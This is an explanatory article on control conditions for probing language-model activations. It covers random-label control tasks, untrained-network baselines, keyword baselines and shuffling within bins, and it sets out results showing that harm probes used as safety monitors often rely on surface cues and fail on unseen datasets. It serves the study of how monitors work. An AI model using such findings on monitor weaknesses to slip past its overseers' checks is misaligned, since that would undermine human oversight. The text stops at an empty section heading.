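# Control conditions in model probing: telling meaning from unusual input

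## What a probe's score leaves open

Probing is a way to find out what information a neural network carries internally while it processes an input. A researcher records the network's internal numbers for many inputs, then trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict some property of the input from those numbers alone. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes a wave of such studies between 2016 and 2019 that looked for properties such as syntactic categories and sentence length. AI safety researchers use probes to predict whether a request is harmful, a statement is true, a reply is deceptive, or a prompt belongs to a test. If the probe works, a researcher might naturally conclude that the model represents harm, truth, or the fact that a test is under way.

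A probe that separates harmful requests from harmless ones may be detecting harm, the word "bomb", or the odd formatting of the file that the harmful prompts came from, and its score alone doesn't show which. Researchers tell these cases apart with control conditions, which are comparisons that keep a suspected confound and remove the property of interest, or keep the property and remove the confound.

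### From tokens to activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention carries information from one token position to another, and a feed-forward network, the MLP, then transforms each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector instead of replacing it, so a running sum builds up from the first layer to the last. Researchers call this sum the residual stream. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez and colleagues write it as

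h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

where h(ℓ) is the stream after layer ℓ, and h′(ℓ) is the stream once that layer's attention has added its share. From the final vector the model computes a probability for every possible next token.

An activation is the vector the model computes for one token at one layer. A 50-token prompt produces 50 activations at every layer, each thousands of numbers long.

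### Training and scoring a probe

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, gives a typical recipe for a harm probe. Pick a layer, run each labelled prompt through the model and average the activations of its last eight tokens, so that every prompt becomes a single vector x. In the model Llama-3.1-8B, x has 4,096 entries. Then fit a logistic regression, which finds a weight vector w and an offset b such that the score

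w·x + b

comes out high for harmful prompts and low for harmless ones. Only the part of x that lies along w affects the score. A few hundred labelled prompts are enough to train such a probe, and running it costs one multiplication of vectors per prompt, which is much of its appeal as a monitoring tool.

An even simpler kind of probe needs no training. Its direction in activation space is the average activation of the harmful prompts minus the average activation of the harmless prompts. A new prompt's score is the projection of its activation onto that direction.

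Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compare both kinds of probe using AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. If two harmful prompts score 3 and 1, and two harmless prompts score 2 and 0, the harmful prompt scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Bajwa and Poesio prefer AUROC to accuracy because accuracy depends on the threshold, and no single threshold suits both kinds of probe. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not on what produced that order.

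### Steering vectors and ablations

A probe leaves the model as it is. Researchers can also change the activations and watch what the model does next.

Steering means adding a vector. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) derived the vector from one pair of prompts, for example one about love and one about hate, by subtracting the second activation from the first. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, and they end in different answer letters, one standing for a behaviour such as sycophancy and the other for its opposite. The steering vector is the mean difference

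v = (1/|D|) Σ [a(p, c⁺) − a(p, c⁻)]

where D is the set of questions, p is a question, c⁺ and c⁻ are the two answers, and a is the activation at the answer letter. To steer, they add a multiple of v to the activation of every token after the user's prompt.

Pairing the prompts should cancel whatever they share, such as topic and length, but not a difference that always accompanies the behaviour. Panickssery and colleagues note that activations in this format always separate by answer letter, so if the sycophantic answer had been "A" in every question, the vector would have encoded "A" as well as sycophancy.

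An ablation removes something. To ablate a direction w, one subtracts from the activation h its component along w:

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

Ablating a whole part of the model, such as an attention unit, means overwriting its output. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, mean ablation with its average over some reference inputs, and resample ablation with the output from a different input. If the model's behaviour changes, the missing part presumably mattered. The choice of replacement also matters. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for the model.

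### Concept, surface cue or strangeness

A harm probe with an AUROC of 0.95 may be responding to the concept of harm, or to a surface cue, which is a feature of wording, format or length that correlates with the label but isn't what the label means. It may also be responding to distributional strangeness, which is how far a text or activation lies from what the model usually processes, regardless of meaning. Strangeness can correlate with the harm label because harmful prompts often come from collections of attacks, which tend to be oddly written.

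Surface cues are easy to find. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) found that word counts alone recover the labels, with an AUROC of 0.993, in a dataset that several studies use for probing test awareness. Strangeness is harder to identify because the word covers at least three different things.

One is unlikely text. The usual measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives to each token. For a text u of N tokens,

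PPL(u) = exp( −(1/N) Σ log P(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁) )

Perplexity measures how unlikely a model finds a text. If the model gives two tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the average negative log-probability is log 4 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model had faced an even choice among four tokens each time. Altering a text can raise its perplexity without changing its meaning. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) did this by adding typos, translating sentences and using Yoda-style word order. They used perplexity as a proxy for how much a text differs from the training data, and confirmed on a model with public training data that it tracked how often the text's word sequences occur in that data. As perplexity rose, probes became worse at separating true statements from false ones, even when they were trained on the altered text. A low score on unusual text is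 therefore weak evidence that the model lacks a concept.

A text can have an unusual format even when each of its tokens is easy to predict. A model has little trouble predicting "(C)" after "(A)" and "(B)", so a multiple-choice exam can have low perplexity and still look nothing like a message from a user. Perplexity won't reveal the unusual format, but a probe might detect it. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) reports that input format alone is enough to perfectly separate tasks that were supposed to differ in the kind of reasoning they require.

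The remaining kind concerns activations rather than text. When researchers add a vector or overwrite part of an activation, they may create a state that no input would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple geometric case. If a model's natural activations for some class fill a disc of radius r around the origin, the points (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and outside the disc, although each coordinate is ordinary on its own. Grant and colleagues found such departures in real models under several common methods. Some are harmless because the difference doesn't affect later layers. Others activate pathways that are inactive on natural input, and these can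 produce the very behaviour the researcher hoped to see.

One can measure this kind of strangeness too. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, fits a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ to activations from ordinary runs and computes the Mahalanobis distance of a new activation a:

D = √[(a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)]

Mahalanobis distance measures how far an activation is from the mean, in units of how much activations normally vary along each axis. A small shift along an axis where they hardly vary therefore counts as a large distance. This may happen even when the prompt is an ordinary sentence, so the prompt's perplexity can't be relied on to detect it.

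### A worked example

Suppose a dataset has 100 harmful prompts, all commands ("Write an email that tricks people into giving up their bank password"), and 100 harmless prompts, all questions ("Why do banks ask for two passwords?"). A classifier that labels every command harmful and every question harmless, regardless of content, gets all 200 right, and so does one that detects harm perfectly. Adding more prompts of the same kind would not distinguish the two classifiers.

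Now rebuild the set with 50 prompts in each combination of content and form. The classifier that reads only form does this:

| | Command | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 50 right | 50 wrong |
| Harmless | 50 wrong | 50 right |

The classifier that reads format scores 50%, which is chance, while the classifier that reads content still scores 100%. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format* is about reasoning tasks, but *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) uses the same four-cell design for test awareness, crossing the purpose of a prompt with its format.

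Real probes tend to fall somewhere in between, and then the scores for each cell are more informative than the total. A probe that judges questions correctly but calls every command harmful would score 75%, because it would be right in three cells and wrong on every harmless command. A probe whose errors were spread evenly over the four cells could get the same total. Tsatsos found a milder version of the first pattern in harm probes, which flagged 29% to 42% of prompts that sound harmful but are benign.

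How to interpret the score also depends on which set the probe was trained on. If a probe trained on the first 200 prompts drops to 50% accuracy on the rebuilt set, it learned form. The model may still represent harm, because nothing in the training data favoured content over form. Finding out whether harm is decodable at all requires training a probe on the balanced set and testing it on new balanced prompts.

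### How a control works

The rebuilt set is a control because the competing explanations predict different scores on it. For any control, one can ask what it holds fixed, what it disrupts, and what score each explanation predicts. If two explanations predict the same score, even a carefully run control can't distinguish between them.

For example, randomly shuffling the words within each harmful prompt preserves its vocabulary and length but breaks its syntax, along with most of the meaning that depends on syntax. The probe's scores should fall if they depend on the meaning of the request, but stay about the same if they depend on keywords.

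But shuffled text is also very unlikely, so its perplexity is high. A probe that responds to strangeness may score the shuffled prompts at least as high as the originals, and so be mistaken for a keyword detector. If the scores fall, the cause may be the lost meaning, or the model may simply process such text badly, as the results of Haller and colleagues would suggest. Shuffling the harmless prompts as well helps. If their scores also jump, harmful keywords can't be the reason, because these prompts don't contain any. One can also compare texts with similar perplexity under the model, although their formats may still differ.

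A control rules out only specific alternative explanations for a probe's score. A harm probe that passes a control for whether prompts are commands or questions may still depend on keywords, since harmful prompts of both kinds can share a vocabulary.

The right baseline for a probe's score is sometimes higher than 0.5. Many studies report a probe's best score over all layers, and the best of thirty meaningless scores will usually be above chance. Noël therefore compares each result with the score that a direction without content gets under the same procedure. Selectivity, which is a probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on arbitrary ones, is based on similar reasoning.

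### Present or used

Even a probe that passes every control on its input shows only that the information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it. A linear probe may find features that the network doesn't use, although *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, notes that people commonly assume otherwise. A layer may hold information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses, and a probe can decode that information just as well. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) explains that in a finite sample, even a direction the network doesn't use will correlate slightly with the property by chance, and a probe fitted without any penalty on large weights can end up relying on such directions.

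A probe can rely on features that have little effect on the model's answers. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke a truth probe's direction into smaller features and ablated them in groups. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer flipped up to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers. Removing features that mattered mainly to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

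Some uses of a probe require only that the information be present in the model. An alarm for harmful requests can rely on information that the model never uses, as long as that information is about harm and remains present when attackers change their phrasing. Explaining why a model refused a request takes more evidence, and the usual test is to steer or ablate the probed representation and see whether the behaviour changes. A null result is hard to interpret because, as Barez and colleagues warn, the model may hold the same information in a second place. Grant and colleagues describe a problem with positive results, which is that the intervention may have pushed the activations to values they never normally take, and the model may be reacting to that.

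## Random labels and untrained networks

A probe is itself a trained model. With enough weights and labelled examples, it may learn to predict a property from other information in the activations, such as the identity of the current word, even if the language model never computes that property. Researchers test for this by training the probe on meaningless labels or on activations from a network with random weights. Neither test changes the text, so unusual input can't explain the result.

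### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the random-label test in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They studied part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe reads the activation of one word and predicts one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. The activations came from ELMo, an early language model, and the true tags came from the Penn Treebank, an annotated corpus of English.

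To build the control task, they assigned a random tag to each distinct word (word type) in the corpus, drawing tags in proportion to how often they occur in the real data. Each word kept its tag in every context, so if "dog" was assigned "past-tense verb", every "dog" in the corpus had that tag. They then trained the same kind of probe on these random tags and tested it on held-out sentences. Selectivity is the accuracy on real tags minus the accuracy on random tags.

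The control task gives each word type one random tag, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe can therefore succeed by recognising the word from its activation and recalling its tag, so accuracy on the control task measures how well the probe can memorise a lookup table. If each occurrence had its own random tag, no probe could beat chance on new sentences.

Larger probes turned out to be very good at this:

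| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Adding a large hidden layer to the probe raised accuracy by a tenth of a point on the real task and by more than 21 points on the meaningless task. Shrinking that layer to ten units restored much of the selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task. The most popular way to restrain probes was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during training, but it didn't reliably help. In probes with two hidden layers, it lowered selectivity from 4.2 to 3.4.

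The control can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe tagged words slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), and several studies had reported the same ordering. But selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which is closer to the input, and that the probe uses it as a shortcut for predicting the tag.

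### Is memorisation a fault?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected that the control task is too unlike language. "Love" is a noun in "love is blind" and a verb elsewhere, but random tagging gives it the same tag every time. This removes the ambiguity that makes real tagging hard, so the ideal solution is a lookup table with a default guess for unknown words. Memorising words is also part of knowing a language, so they saw no reason to favour probes that are bad at it.

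They proposed treating probing as an estimate of mutual information, which is how much an activation R reduces uncertainty about a tag T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag before the activation is known, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. A probe's average loss can't fall below H(T | R), so subtracting the loss from H(T) gives a lower bound on the information. On this view, one should always use the most accurate probe available because it gives the tightest bound, and the representation encoding the tags and the probe learning them are not competing explanations.

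Pimentel and colleagues still used a baseline. They replaced each activation with a vector that depends only on the word, not its context, and measured how much information was lost. For tagging, a multilingual version of the language model BERT beat these context-free vectors in only five of eleven languages, each time by less than 9%. For labelling the grammatical relation between two words, which depends more on context, the advantage was at most 12%. Most of what a tagging probe finds can therefore be predicted from the word alone. Hewitt and Liang suspected this, and the comparison supports them without using random labels.

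On the information view, as Pimentel and colleagues point out, if different sentences always produce different activations, the activations contain as much information about any property of a sentence as the sentence itself does. By the same reasoning, any activations from which a request could be recovered also contain the information about whether it is harmful. A probe can usefully measure how easily that information can be extracted, but Pimentel and colleagues left ease of extraction for others to define.

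Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offered a definition. Imagine a sender who has the labels and a receiver who has only the activations. The sender transmits a small first block of labels without compression. Both sides then train the same probe on that block, use its predictions to compress the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until the dataset is finished. The total cost in bits is

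L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(next block of labels | activations)

where K is the number of possible labels, t₁ is the size of the first block, and pᵢ is the probe trained on the blocks sent up to that point. A label to which the probe gives a probability of 1/2 costs one bit, and a label at 0.99 costs about 0.014 bits. A probe that becomes accurate after a few examples produces a short code, while a probe that has to memorise thousands of words first pays for its slow start.

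On ELMo's embedding layer, which represents words without context, a probe with two hidden layers was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%). Selectivity was therefore negative, which would suggest that the layer holds no information about parts of speech. But the code length was 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones, so the real tags were much easier to learn. One layer up, the probe reached 91.9% accuracy on the random tags with a code length of 515 kilobits, and 97.5% on the real tags with 96 kilobits. Voita and Titov repeated the embedding-layer comparison with ten probe designs. Accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of them, but the real tags had shorter codes in all ten.

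Low selectivity is also ambiguous, because it may mean that the probe is powerful or that words are easy to recognise in the activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the language model instead of fitting a separate classifier to its activations. The probe reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real tags. This made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that accuracy on random labels can only come from the probe. The labels depend on word identity, which a language model certainly represents.

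### Choosing what to shuffle

Assigning random labels by word type suits a probe that classifies one word at a time. A harm probe usually gets one label per prompt, and prompts seldom repeat. If a researcher randomly labels 300 unrelated prompts and trains a linear probe with 4,096 weights on them, the probe can fit nearly any labelling of those prompts perfectly. It will then score about 50% on new prompts, because their random labels are unrelated to the training labels. This control can detect a leak between the training and test data but not much else. To be informative, the random labels have to preserve some structure that the probe could use instead of the property.

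That structure may be a hidden state's position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would recover the answer when patched in. Patching succeeds more often with states from early positions than late ones, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control gives every state at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by recovering the position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but breaks the link between labels and individual states. All 50 probes beat the shuffled control. The average selectivity, measured as a difference in AUROC, was 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

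He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, used the same idea for token frequency and length. They studied the unembedding matrix, which has one row per token and turns a model's final activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. They tested whether probes could predict from a token's row whether it belonged to a category such as animals. Animal words may be rarer or longer than average, so a probe may be detecting rarity rather than anything about animals. The researchers therefore grouped tokens into bins by frequency, length, row norm, spacing and token class, and shuffled the category labels only within each bin.

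A small example shows why the bins matter. Suppose 10 of 100 common tokens and 40 of 100 rare tokens belong to the category. A classifier that puts every rare token in the category finds 40 of the 50 members and correctly rejects 90 of the 150 non-members. Its balanced accuracy, the average of those two rates, is 0.70. Shuffling all 200 labels together spreads the members evenly and lowers the score to about 0.50, so the classifier would appear to detect something more than frequency. Shuffling within bins leaves 10 members among the common tokens and 40 among the rare ones, so the score stays at exactly 0.70, which shows that the classifier detects only frequency.

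In Pythia-160M, the median balanced accuracy across 35 categories rose from 0.499 before training to 0.874 at the end. By training step 512, accuracy for 33 of the categories exceeded the 95th percentiles of both the binned shuffles and random token sets with matched properties. By step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training, this was true of all 35. Early in training, some categories were predictable from frequency, length and the other listed properties alone, which an ordinary shuffle wouldn't have revealed.

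### Untrained encoders

The other approach keeps the real labels and randomises the network. If a probe does just as well on the activations of an untrained network with the same architecture, the model's training didn't make the property readable.

Probes can score surprisingly well on untrained networks. Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's word embeddings through an untrained network and got 96.3% on part-of-speech tagging with a linear probe, close to the score for ELMo's second layer. Voita and Titov got 91.3% from the embeddings alone, 95.7% after passing them through layers of random weights, and 97.8% from ELMo's trained first layer. The random layers helped because they mix information about neighbouring words into each vector, which the probe can use. An untrained network is therefore a demanding baseline, since its output retains much of the text in scrambled form.

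Code length separated trained from random layers more clearly than accuracy did. For tagging, the code length was 192 kilobits for the trained layer and 294 for the random one. But for coreference (deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing), one of the paper's two ways of estimating code length gave the random network a slightly shorter code than ELMo's second layer.

Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, blamed the test data. In edge probing, a probe sees the activations for one or two phrases in a sentence and predicts a label, such as "person" for "Napoleon Bonaparte". If "Google" appears in the training data only as an organisation, a probe can label it correctly in the test data from memory. Across 17 datasets, the share of test items that a probe could solve this way ranged from 3% to 98%.

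They removed those items and compared BERT with a randomly initialised copy. On the Penn Treebank, with a one-hidden-layer probe, BERT's score fell from about 97% to 84% and the random copy's from about 83% to 49%, so the gap grew from 14 points to 35. With a linear probe on another tagging corpus, BERT scored 80% after filtering and the random copy scored 26%. The random networks' scores fell more than the trained networks' in 11 of the 17 datasets, so much of the random networks' apparent skill came from memorised labels.

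The gap didn't appear in every case. A linear probe that judged whether two words are grammatically linked scored 64% with BERT and 63% with random weights on the filtered Penn Treebank. A one-hidden-layer probe scored 87% and 80%, so BERT's advantage on this task appeared mainly with the nonlinear probe. Ray Choudhury and Kalra conclude that with large datasets and clean test items, ordinary accuracy may be enough to separate trained from random networks. Their result also means that a low score from an untrained network is informative only about the test set it was measured on.

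### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Probes need labels. A sparse autoencoder is supposed to find a model's concepts without them, by rewriting each activation x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

x ≈ b + Σ zⱼ dⱼ

where b is a constant vector. Each direction dⱼ is called a feature, and its strength zⱼ is zero on most inputs. The autoencoder's encoder computes the strengths, and its decoder holds the directions. To judge whether a feature is interpretable, researchers usually show a language model some passages on which the feature is active and ask for a description. They then test how well a language model can use the description to predict where the feature is active elsewhere.

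In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this procedure on networks that had learned nothing. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, they trained autoencoders on the trained network, the same network before training, and copies with their weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance. They also fed the trained network a new random vector for every token, even when the same token repeated.

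The descriptions predicted activity at close to chance when the input was random vectors. With ordinary text, the randomised networks often scored about as well as the trained ones, and in the largest model the scores overlapped across the layers. The gap was wider in the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding that the same kind of score distinguished trained from random one-layer transformers.

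Single words probably explain much of this. A feature that is active only on "bank" is easy to describe and easy to predict, and a random network keeps "bank" distinct from other words without any training. Heap and colleagues measured how far each feature's activity spreads over different tokens, using the entropy

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

where pₜ is the share of the feature's activity that falls on token t. A feature active only on "bank" has an entropy of 0, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained networks entropy rose with depth, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the randomised networks it stayed low. Entropy isn't a measure of abstractness by itself, because the features found with random input vectors also had high entropy while corresponding to nothing. High entropy together with a good description is harder to get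 from a random network.

### Freezing part of the autoencoder

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomised part of the autoencoder. In the frozen-decoder version, the decoder's directions are random and fixed, while the encoder trains as usual. In the frozen-encoder version, fixed random weights determine which inputs favour each feature, and training adjusts only the activation threshold and the decoder. In the soft-frozen-decoder version, the decoder's directions start random and can move during training, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting point.

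The table gives their results for one autoencoder design on a middle layer of the model Gemma-2-2B. Explained variance measures how well the autoencoder reconstructs activations. Probing accuracy measures how well a classifier detects a concept using only the single best feature for it. The editing score measures whether changing features alters one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others.

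| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

According to the paper's summary, the random baselines match trained autoencoders, but no single baseline does so on every measure. Among these baselines, the frozen decoder scores best on probing but edits badly, while the soft-frozen decoder scores best on editing but is worse at probing. In 30 comparisons across models and layers, the trained autoencoder was significantly better in all 30 on explained variance, in 21 on probing and in 20 on editing. Even so, the differences in probing and editing are often small, so a good score on either does not prove that the features are real.

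The fully trained autoencoder had an average interpretability score of 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88, where 0.5 is chance. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the score depends on when a feature is active, which is determined by the encoder, and the encoder trains normally in both frozen-decoder versions. Only the frozen-encoder version tests whether random activation patterns can look meaningful, and about 30% of its features scored above 0.7. In a dictionary of 73,728 features, that would be about 22,000, enough for a researcher to find persuasive examples easily.

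The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 to a direction perpendicular to that starting point. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Training can therefore change each feature substantially, and the random parts can partly cancel when several features are added together. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, the editing score fell only to 0.68, but even this limit allows a cosine of 0.31 with a learned direction.

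Their most direct evidence comes from artificial activations, which they built from 3,200 known directions, some active far more often than others. All four autoencoder designs they tested explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, mostly the most frequent ones. The fourth recovered 43%.

### What individual features do

Heap and colleagues don't conclude that autoencoders learn nothing from trained models, and Korznikov and colleagues call their own work a critique of evaluation methods. Two sets of features can have the same average score even when one contains abstract features and the other contains single-word features. They can also differ in their causal effects, which are natural to compare because a random network has no competent behaviour for a feature to influence.

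He and colleagues tested individual features this way. They built a sparse dictionary from the rows of Pythia-1B's unembedding matrix and looked for the features behind subject–verb agreement, such as preferring "are" to "is" after a plural subject. They selected eight features on half of their examples and tested them on the other half, using activations from early in training and the dictionary's reconstruction of the final matrix. Removing the eight features cut accuracy from 0.900 to 0.487, while removing random features with similar norms and activity gave 0.931. Keeping only the eight gave 0.938. Eight such features would barely change an average over randomly sampled features.

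When Korznikov and colleagues gave their probes the five best features for each concept instead of one, the best frozen versions of the autoencoders still came within 3% to 8% of the trained ones. This counts against another possible defence of autoencoders, that their features carry meaning in groups. The researchers add that if features had meaning only in groups, the usual practice of labelling and steering them one at a time would be undermined.

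### Cues that go with the true label

Random labels rule out a probe that succeeds by memorising, but not one that detects the wrong property. In the earlier dataset of 100 harmful commands and 100 harmless questions, a probe that detects only commands gets every prompt right. With random labels, its accuracy on new prompts falls to about 50%, so its selectivity is 50 points. A probe that detects harm has the same selectivity, because random labels break the link with both harm and commands. The same is true if the harmful prompts are strangely written and the probe detects the strangeness. High selectivity therefore shows only that the activations encode something that goes with the labels, though Barez and colleagues take it as a sign that the representation encodes the target property.

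An untrained network can help show whether a probe relies on cues other than meaning. Random weights preserve information about question marks and individual words quite well, so a probe that relies on them should do nearly as well on an untrained network as on a trained one. This control misses cues that depend on training, such as how improbable a prompt is, because an untrained network can't usefully predict which text is likely. A harm probe that works on a trained model and fails on an untrained one may therefore be detecting either harm or text to which the trained model assigns low probability.

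Shuffling labels within bins can control for a cue the researcher has thought of. In the dataset of commands and questions, the researcher would put the commands in one bin and the questions in the other. Every prompt in a bin has the same label, so shuffling changes nothing, and the control probe scores 100%, just as the real one does. Selectivity is then zero, which correctly shows that this dataset can't separate harm from grammatical form.

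## Keyword baselines and cue words placed in innocent text

Shuffling labels within bins works only for cues that the researcher has listed in advance. A keyword baseline, which requires less foresight, is a second classifier trained only on the words in each text. The researcher compares its score with the probe's. If word counts predict the label as well as activations do, the researcher can't conclude from the dataset that the activations hold anything more. In a related design, the researcher tests the probe on texts that keep the words or phrasing of the target class but lack its meaning, and counts how often the probe still responds.

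### What word counts can predict

A common baseline is naive Bayes, which adds up the evidence from each word as if the words were independent. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the score of a prompt is

Σ log [ P(wᵢ | harmful) / P(wᵢ | harmless) ]

where the sum runs over its words wᵢ. If "bomb" is 20 times as frequent in harmful prompts as in harmless ones, each occurrence adds log 20, or about 3. Word order has no effect unless the classifier also counts n-grams, which are runs of two or more neighbouring words. Another common baseline fits a logistic regression to TF-IDF values, which are word counts with less weight on words that occur in most texts.

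Keyword classifiers do well on several properties that safety researchers probe for. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), TF-IDF alone reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 on toxicity and jailbreaking, where slurs and stock attack phrases reveal the label. On sentiment it reached only 0.83, against 0.97 for a method that uses activations, because a usually negative word like "bad" can appear in praise, as in "not bad". *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that a TF-IDF classifier trained on model responses trailed the activation probes by 0.01 to 0.03 in a Gemma model and 0.03 to 0.08 in a Llama model.

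A probe's advantage can look much smaller against a keyword baseline than against a random-label control. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) trained probes to recognise ten emotions. The best reached 63.6% accuracy, while a probe trained on shuffled labels reached 10.6%, close to the 10% expected by chance. TF-IDF, which classifies text using word counts, reached 54.6%, so the best probe beat it by only 9 points, compared with 53 points over the shuffled-label control.

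The comparison is fair only if the baseline has enough training data and the same text as the probe. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, the toxicity baseline rose from 0.84 with 500 labels to 0.90 with about 5,000. *Why2Speak* (2026) used probes to predict a model's decision whether to intervene. The probes beat a TF-IDF classifier only modestly before the model wrote out its reasoning, and by a wide margin afterwards. The paper concludes that information about the decision forms during reasoning. But its baseline used only the prompt, and the written reasoning may state the decision explicitly. A keyword classifier given the reasoning too might close much of the gap.

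If a fair keyword baseline performs as well as the probe, surface cues are sufficient to predict the labels on this dataset. The tie doesn't show which cues the probe uses, because a perfect detector of harm would also tie with the baseline where keywords reveal the label. Beating the baseline is limited evidence too, since word counts mostly miss word order, formatting and how improbable a text is, and a probe could use any of these without representing harm.

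### Harm probes on unseen datasets

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, used both designs on probes for harmful prompts. They trained simple classifiers on the activation of each prompt's last token in models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, using one harmful and one harmless dataset for each classifier. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same two datasets. Naive Bayes on n-grams was between 84% and 100% accurate, and above 95% for most pairs of datasets.

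They then tested the probes on datasets that played no part in training. The harmless training prompts always came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. These are two of the fourteen combinations of model and harmful training set:

| Model and harmful training set | Accuracy on familiar datasets | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
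| Llama-3.1-70B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.6% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

Each unseen dataset contains only one class, so the errors are easy to interpret. The 8B probe flagged 14% of the harmless prompts in Dolly and 29% to 42% of the harmful prompts in other datasets, which is weak separation in the right direction. The 70B probe flagged about 5% of the harmless prompts and less than 1% of the harmful ones. A lower threshold might have improved the 8B result somewhat, but the 70B probe flagged harmless prompts about ten times as often as harmful ones.

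Grammatical form may be part of the reason. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions and Alpaca mostly of instructions, so a probe trained on the two can do well by flagging questions. The harmful requests in AdvBench are phrased as instructions.

Broader training data seems to help. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) used 13 safety benchmarks and tested each probe on one left out of its training. On Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary probe reached an AUROC of about 0.81 on HarmBench. That is well above the 0.5 expected by chance, though it isn't directly comparable with the 29% above, which is an accuracy at a fixed threshold. When they appended an instruction to classify the input and read the activation there, average AUROC rose by up to 4 points. Asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" helped about as much as asking for "malicious" and "benign".

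David and Fomin argue that trigger words can't explain the improvement, because the "A" and "B" instruction contains no attack vocabulary. They are right about the improvement, but the prompts still contain such vocabulary, and the probe may depend on it for the rest of its score. They don't claim that the probe detects harm itself. They also cite an earlier study by Fomin, in which AUROC fell by 8 to 16 points on unseen datasets and shortcuts specific to the training datasets didn't causally account for the gap. A drop on unseen data is a reason to suspect surface cues, but it can have other causes.

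### Cleaned and paraphrased prompts

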